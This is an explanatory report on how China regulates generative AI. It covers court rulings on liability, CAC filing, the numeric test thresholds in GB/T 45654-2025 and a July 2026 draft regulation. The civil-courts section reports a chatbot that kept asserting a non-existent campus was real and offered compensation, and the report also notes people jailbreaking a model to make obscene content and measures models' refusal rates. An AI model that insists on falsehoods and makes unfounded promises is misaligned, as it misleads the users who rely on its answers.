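Yang and colleagues would divide liability for harm in a similar way. The provider would be responsible if a loosely related prompt led the model to reproduce infringing material from its training data. The user would be responsible if they had pasted the material into the prompt, and the two would be jointly liable if both contributed. Providers would have to keep prompts, outputs and generation logs as evidence, and a court could presume a provider was at fault if it refused to hand over these records. This would ease the burden on small app makers, but storing so many conversations would reduce users' privacy.

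### Civil courts look for fault

The most detailed ruling on a chatbot's false answer comes from the Hangzhou Internet Court. In June 2025, a user asked an AI app about applying to a university, and the app described a campus that did not exist. When the user objected, the app repeated that the campus was real and offered 100,000 yuan in compensation if the answer was wrong. After the user showed it the university's official information, the app replied that the answer was wrong and suggested suing in that court. The user sued there for 9,999 yuan.

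The court dismissed the claim, as 浙江法治报's *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026) reports. It held that an AI cannot make a legally binding promise for itself or for the company. It also used the Interim Measures to classify the app as a service rather than a product, which ruled out strict product liability. The claim therefore fell under Article 1165(1) of the Civil Code, the general rule that people are liable for harm they cause to others through fault.

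The court set out three duties for deciding whether the company was at fault. A provider must strictly review output for content the law bans, warn users prominently that answers may be wrong, and use the industry's usual methods to improve accuracy. The company had displayed warnings and used retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before answering, so the court found no fault. The user had also failed to prove any loss, or that the false answer had influenced the application.

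Neither side appealed, and the judgment is final. Song and Wang date it to December 2025, while Liang, in *Hangzhou AI hallucination case*, gives January 2026.

Article 9 does not appear in the newspaper's account of the court's reasoning, but the duty to review banned content comes close to a producer's responsibility. In a comment printed with the report, Cheng went further than the court and called this a duty of result, meaning a provider is at fault as soon as its model generates illegal content. Cheng's March 2026 article seems less strict. It treats providers' statutory duties as duties to take suitable measures, which a provider can fulfil even if false output gets through.

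Two copyright cases about Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, show how the provider's role can vary with the service. The Guangzhou Internet Court treated an AI provider much like a producer. In February 2024 it held the provider liable for the output itself, including for violating the right of reproduction, according to Linklaters' *China: First AI output copyright infringement case*. The Hangzhou Internet Court treated a provider more like a platform in a case about a service where users uploaded Ultraman pictures, trained their own image models and shared them. It found that the provider had not directly created or distributed the infringing content but had contributed by failing to take reasonable precautions, as the law firm Hogan Lovells explains. An appeal court upheld the ruling on 30 December 2024, according to CMS's *Shanghai Xinchuanghua Cultural Development Co., Ltd. v Hangzhou Shuimu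 Intelligent Technology*.

In another Hangzhou case, a court held two companies liable under unfair competition law because the AI writing tools they ran generated fake product recommendations for a social media platform. The court ordered them to stop the service and pay 100,000 yuan, according to the OECD's AI incident database entry *China's First AI-Generated Fake Review Case Ruled* (2026).

On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued 24 provisions to make such rulings more consistent. Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that the provisions guide courts in applying existing law but do not create new law. They make fault the general basis for liability when AI causes harm, unless a law provides otherwise. Judges should consider how far each party could foresee and control the risk, and what it did to prevent harm.

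The provisions also resemble the notice rule that Cheng would deny to AI providers. A provider may be liable if it receives proper notice that its service is generating content that violates someone's personality rights, such as reputation or privacy, and fails to act promptly. Users who deliberately prompt a model to produce infringing content may be liable too. A court could still find a provider at fault for poor precautions even if no one had notified it.

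### Criminal courts and the makers of obscene content

In September 2025, the Xuhui District People's Court in Shanghai sentenced the two developers of Alien Chat, a companion chatbot launched in 2023, to prison for what their service generated. One received four years and the other 18 months. Police had detained them in April 2024, when the app had 116,000 registered users, including 24,000 who paid. The Star's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026) reports that the court sampled 12,495 chats from 150 paying users and found obscene material in 3,618 of them, or 29%. According to China Daily, the app used an overseas AI model.

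The offence was making pornographic material for profit, so the case came under criminal law and did not depend on Article 9. It still raises the question of who "makes" a chatbot's output, since the obscene passages arose in conversations between paying users and a model. The developers appealed. In the latest known development, the Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court adjourned the hearing in January 2026 to wait for expert opinions on technical questions (Zhang, 2026, *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial*).

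In a case reported in September 2026, a Zhejiang court sentenced six people who had bypassed an AI model's safety controls to produce and sell obscene content. They had generated hundreds of thousands of images, according to OECD's *Chinese Court Sentences Six for Using Jailbroken AI to Produce and Sell Obscene Content* (2026). The Alien Chat defendants, by contrast, had built and run the service that their customers used.

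## How does the CAC test and enforce the content rules on AI models?

The CAC checks AI models mainly through filing. A company tests its own model with questions on banned and sensitive subjects, compares the results with limits set by the standards committee TC260, and submits a report. TC260's early test documents took their definition of illegal and unhealthy information from the 2019 Provisions, but the national standard now in force does not.

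### The CAC's powers in 2019 and 2023

The CAC issued the 2019 Provisions alone, and Article 3 makes it the national coordinator of online content governance. Its local offices do the same in their own areas, and other agencies act within their existing duties. The CAC can inspect how platforms manage content, but the 2019 Provisions do not require a platform to submit anything before launch.

Under the Interim Measures, the CAC leads a larger group of agencies. Article 16, in AGORA's translation, gives oversight duties to the seven agencies that signed the measures and to the press and publication regulator, which did not sign them. Article 17 contains the main check on AI models. If a service can influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file the service under the rules for the algorithm registry.

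Article 6 of the April 2023 draft would have required every company offering generative AI to the public to submit an assessment to the CAC before launch. The final version covers fewer services and does not specify when the assessment is due. For large chatbots, however, the CAC's practice seems close to the draft. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that the CAC was requiring companies such as ByteDance, Alibaba and Moonshot to take part in a review in which officials put batches of questions to their models.

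Article 19 of the Interim Measures lets inspectors ask a provider where its training data came from, how its staff labelled the data and how its algorithm works. Inspectors mostly need to see posts and moderation records when they check a social media platform, but when they check a chatbot they may also need to know why the model gives a certain answer.

Article 20 of the Interim Measures deals with foreign services and names only the CAC. If a service offered from outside mainland China breaks Chinese law or the Measures, the CAC must notify "relevant organs" to take technical measures, which in practice can mean blocking the service. The 2019 Provisions have no such article. Article 20's wording is close to that of Article 50 of the 2016 Cybersecurity Law, which uses the same procedure to block banned information from abroad.

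The CAC gained these powers without the fines proposed in the draft, so any fine has to come from a higher-ranking law.

### How the 2019 lists entered the tests

The most explicit link between the 2019 Provisions and AI testing is a definition in the test requirements of the National Information Security Standardization Technical Committee (TC260). The 2023 draft, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)*, defines "illegal and unhealthy information" as the 11 illegal and 9 unhealthy kinds in the 2019 Provisions. TC260 kept the definition in the final version of February 2024, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*.

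Both versions use the term to limit what a model can be trained on. A company may not use a data source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or unhealthy. Under the 2024 version, the company checks one sample before collecting the data and another afterwards. If 60 of 1,000 posts sampled from a web forum fail, the rate is 6% and the company has to leave out the whole forum.

The 2019 lists supplied the formal definition, under which celebrity gossip and misleading headlines would count towards the 5%, and many entertainment sites might fail. But a note in the 2024 document says that the term refers "mainly" to 29 risks in an appendix, which TC260 modelled on Article 4 of the Interim Measures. Ordinary gossip is not among these risks unless it harms someone's reputation or privacy. A tester would therefore mostly look for the risks in the appendix.

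The current national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET's translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), is listed under the State Administration for Market Regulation, one of the two agencies that issued the standard. TC260 managed the drafting, and participants included Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek.

The standard keeps the 5% limit and the phrase "illegal and unhealthy information", but it drops the definition and relies on the note alone. Its references include the Interim Measures but not the 2019 Provisions. It also leaves out the 2024 requirements that providers screen users' input to guide the model towards "positive" content and exclude from training data any information blocked under China's cybersecurity rules.

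The list of risks did not change. It has 31 items, made up of the 29 above and two about accuracy and usefulness in sensitive services such as medical advice. The five groups follow the five clauses of Article 4 in order:

| Group of risks | Number of risks | Clause of the Interim Measures | Minimum test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content against core socialist values | 8 | Art. 4(1) | 400 |
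| Discrimination | 9 | Art. 4(2) | 450 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Art. 4(3) | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Art. 4(4) | 140 |
| Inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services | 2 | Art. 4(5) | 40 |

The eight risks in the top row are the items prohibited by Article 4(1), listed under a new heading. "Core socialist values" therefore has a fairly narrow meaning in the tests. A model's answers violate these values if they incite subversion or promote terrorism, for example, but the answers do not have to express the values.

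### The 2025 tests in numbers

The standard sets these limits for training data and for the model's answers:

| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Limit | Result needed at the minimum sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable | At most 160 items fail |
| Generated answers | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable | At least 900 answers pass |
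| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused | At least 285 refusals |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused | At most 15 refusals |

To test a model's answers, a company writes at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks and updates them every month. The minimums for the individual risks add up to 1,130, so the company can choose the subjects of the other 870. It then draws at least 1,000 questions at random and puts them to the model. An answer passes if it contains none of the 31 risks. The company judges one sample by hand and another with software, such as keyword filters, and at least 90% of the answers in each sample must pass.

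Because the standard has no separate pass mark for each risk, a model can pass overall despite a serious weakness in one area. Suppose 50 of the 2,000 questions concern separatism. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of them, and the model could fail all 25 and still pass if it failed no more than 75 others.

The company also needs two more sets of at least 500 questions each. One contains questions the model should refuse, with at least 20 for each of the 17 risks concerning core socialist values and discrimination. The other contains questions it should answer, on subjects including China's political system, beliefs, history, ethnic groups and revolutionary martyrs, as well as gender, age, occupation and health.

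The set of questions that a model should answer stops companies from relying on blanket refusal. A chatbot that refused every question about Chinese politics or history would do very well on the questions it should refuse, and probably also on generated answers, because a refusal rarely contains anything illegal. But it would refuse far more than 15 of the 300 questions it should answer. To pass, it might have to explain who a revolutionary martyr was while refusing to write an insulting joke about the same person.

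The limit applies only to refusals, so it does little to make answers complete or frank. A chatbot can answer a question about the political system with two sentences from an official textbook and pass. Specialised models may also refuse questions outside their field. For example, a company may treat history as outside a medical chatbot's field and move history to the questions the model should refuse.

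These numbers come from a recommended standard, not a compulsory one, as the "T" in GB/T indicates. The 90% pass rate is in the main text, but the size of the question sets and the two limits on refusal are in an appendix "for reference". In 2024, the refusal limits were in the main text. Still, the standard is meant to support filing, so a company that ignores it would need another way to convince the regulator. In its introduction, CSET questions how enforceable the stricter requirements are when Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

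Under the 2024 document, a company that missed a requirement could explain the failure and describe a plan to fix it, or show that another measure was just as safe. Companies could assess themselves or hire an outside assessor. For a self-assessment, the company's legal representative and the managers responsible for the safety and legal parts had to sign the report.

### Filings, app stores and penalties

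By 31 October 2026, companies had completed filings for 1,245 generative AI services, according to the CAC's 20 November notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Local CAC offices had also registered 955 apps or features under a separate procedure for products that directly use a model someone else has already filed, for example through a programming interface.

Registrations are growing much faster than filings. In May and June, companies completed 120 filings and 68 registrations, according to *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), a report by the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经. In September and October, they completed 133 filings and 224 registrations. More apps therefore depend on tests that another company ran on the underlying model. The notices do not include the number of rejected applications, so they cannot show how hard it is to pass.

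The CAC also requires apps and features already on the market to display the name of the model they use and its filing or registration number. This lets users and app stores check whether a product has gone through the procedure.

Apple has made such checks part of its app store. TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026) describes a new page where developers submit compliance information for apps distributed in mainland China. The page covers chatbots, image and video generators, and tools that edit voices or faces. Developers must provide the information when they submit a new app, and they have until 31 January 2027 to provide it for existing apps. Those who use another company's technology may also have to upload an agreement showing they have permission.

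This could matter more to an app developer than a fine, because a store can keep an app from reaching users. Apple is subject to the same rules. Its AI service, Apple Intelligence, completed a filing covering tablets and laptops in November 2026, 第一财经 reported.

Regulators have also punished services for what their models wrote. In 2024, the CAC's office in the Jiulongpo district of Chongqing found that Kaishanhou (开山猴), an AI writing website, had generated content banned by law. Under the Cybersecurity Law and the Interim Measures, it issued a warning, ordered the operator to correct the problem and suspended the writing tool for 15 days.

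Other penalties on AI apps concern privacy. A January 2026 report by Jin Xin on the news site Huanqiu describes a Beijing company whose app collected data on which other apps people installed and deleted. The app also asked for unnecessary access to phone storage when people used features such as AI portraits. The regulator fined the company under the laws on cybersecurity and personal information. The report also covers the latest amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, which revised the penalties and added an article on supporting and supervising AI.

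The CAC also runs campaigns against several kinds of content at once. In September 2026, People's Daily Online reported the second phase of a campaign against the misuse of AI, which targeted false information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation and harm to minors. The 2019 Provisions classify vulgar content as unhealthy, but the Interim Measures do not mention it. The CAC can still act against it because the 2019 Provisions apply directly to people who post AI-generated material and to the platforms that carry it.

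The CAC's work on AI extends beyond banned content. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes stronger enforcement that year to labelling requirements and new rules for particular sectors.

### How Chinese models answer political questions

Chinese models refuse political questions far more often than American ones. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. Four of the models were Chinese (BaiChuan, ChatGLM, Ernie Bot and DeepSeek), and five were versions of OpenAI's GPT and Meta's Llama. DeepSeek refused 36% of the questions and Ernie Bot 32%, while the GPT and Llama models refused fewer than 3%. When the Chinese models answered, their replies were generally shorter and less accurate.

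DeepSeek refused 36% of Pan and Xu's questions but could still meet the 5% limit in the 2025 standard. The questions covered politically sensitive subjects, including events that Chinese censors had suppressed online. A company preparing for filing could put many of those questions in the set its model should refuse.

The study cannot isolate the effect of the 2019 Provisions, because it compares models from different countries rather than models trained with and without those rules. Every Chinese provider is also subject to the Cybersecurity Law, which bans much of the same political content. A model could also repeat official views even if its developer added no filter, because censors had removed material from the Chinese internet for decades before anyone trained a chatbot on it. Companies may also make their models refuse more than the law requires, to be safe.

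A better test would use content that only the 2019 Provisions restrict. If Chinese models avoided harmless celebrity gossip or exaggerated headlines much more often than foreign models did, the 2019 list of unhealthy information would be a plausible cause.

### The July 2026 draft

On 3 July 2026, the CAC published a draft that would replace the State Council's 2000 measures on internet information services. The draft would expand the measures from 27 articles to 94 and combine duties now spread over dozens of rules, including those on generative AI, according to MLex's *China proposes unified internet rules covering AI, platforms, content services* (2026). The CAC prepared the draft with the industry and police ministries, and this was its second public consultation.

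Article 24 of the draft, as published by Xinhua, lists nine groups of banned content. It names most of the subjects that the Interim Measures leave to other laws, including state secrets, religious policy, superstition, gambling, and heroes and martyrs. It also adds a ban on insulting soldiers and veterans. It bans false or "misleading" information only if that information disturbs economic and social order.

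Article 25 is closer to the 2019 Provisions, and much of its Chinese wording, including 防范和抵制制作、复制、发布, comes from their Article 7. It requires online services to "prevent and resist" unhealthy information and keep it out of prominent places. It gives fewer examples of such information: hype about major policies, emergencies or legal cases, and content that could harm minors. Under Article 27, a service that discovers unhealthy information must stop transmitting it, keep records and report it, just as it must with illegal content.

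The draft would raise these rules to the rank of an administrative regulation. Article 4(1) of the Interim Measures covers content banned by such regulations, so the new list would apply to AI providers without any change to the Interim Measures. Article 25 of the draft would also require AI providers that count as internet information services to prevent unhealthy information, so it would no longer matter much whether the term "content producer" in Article 9 of the Interim Measures includes that duty.

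A separate section of the draft covers "intelligent information services", or online services that use AI. Providers would have to label generated content and manage it with both technical tools and human staff, China's state broadcaster reported. The draft would ban anyone from maliciously removing, altering, forging or hiding the labels. Recommendation systems would not be allowed to record illegal or unhealthy subjects as a user's interests and then push similar material. Providers also could not force people to use AI services, according to 第一财经's summary.

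Article 4 would state in the regulation itself that the CAC supervises online content nationwide and enforces the rules on it. That role is now based partly on the State Council's 2014 authorisation.

The consultation closed on 2 August 2026. A law firm's bulletin of 27 August in *China Legal Update* (射手矢, 森脇 and colleagues, 2026) still listed the measures as a draft for comment. The 2000 measures remain in force until the State Council adopts a replacement.
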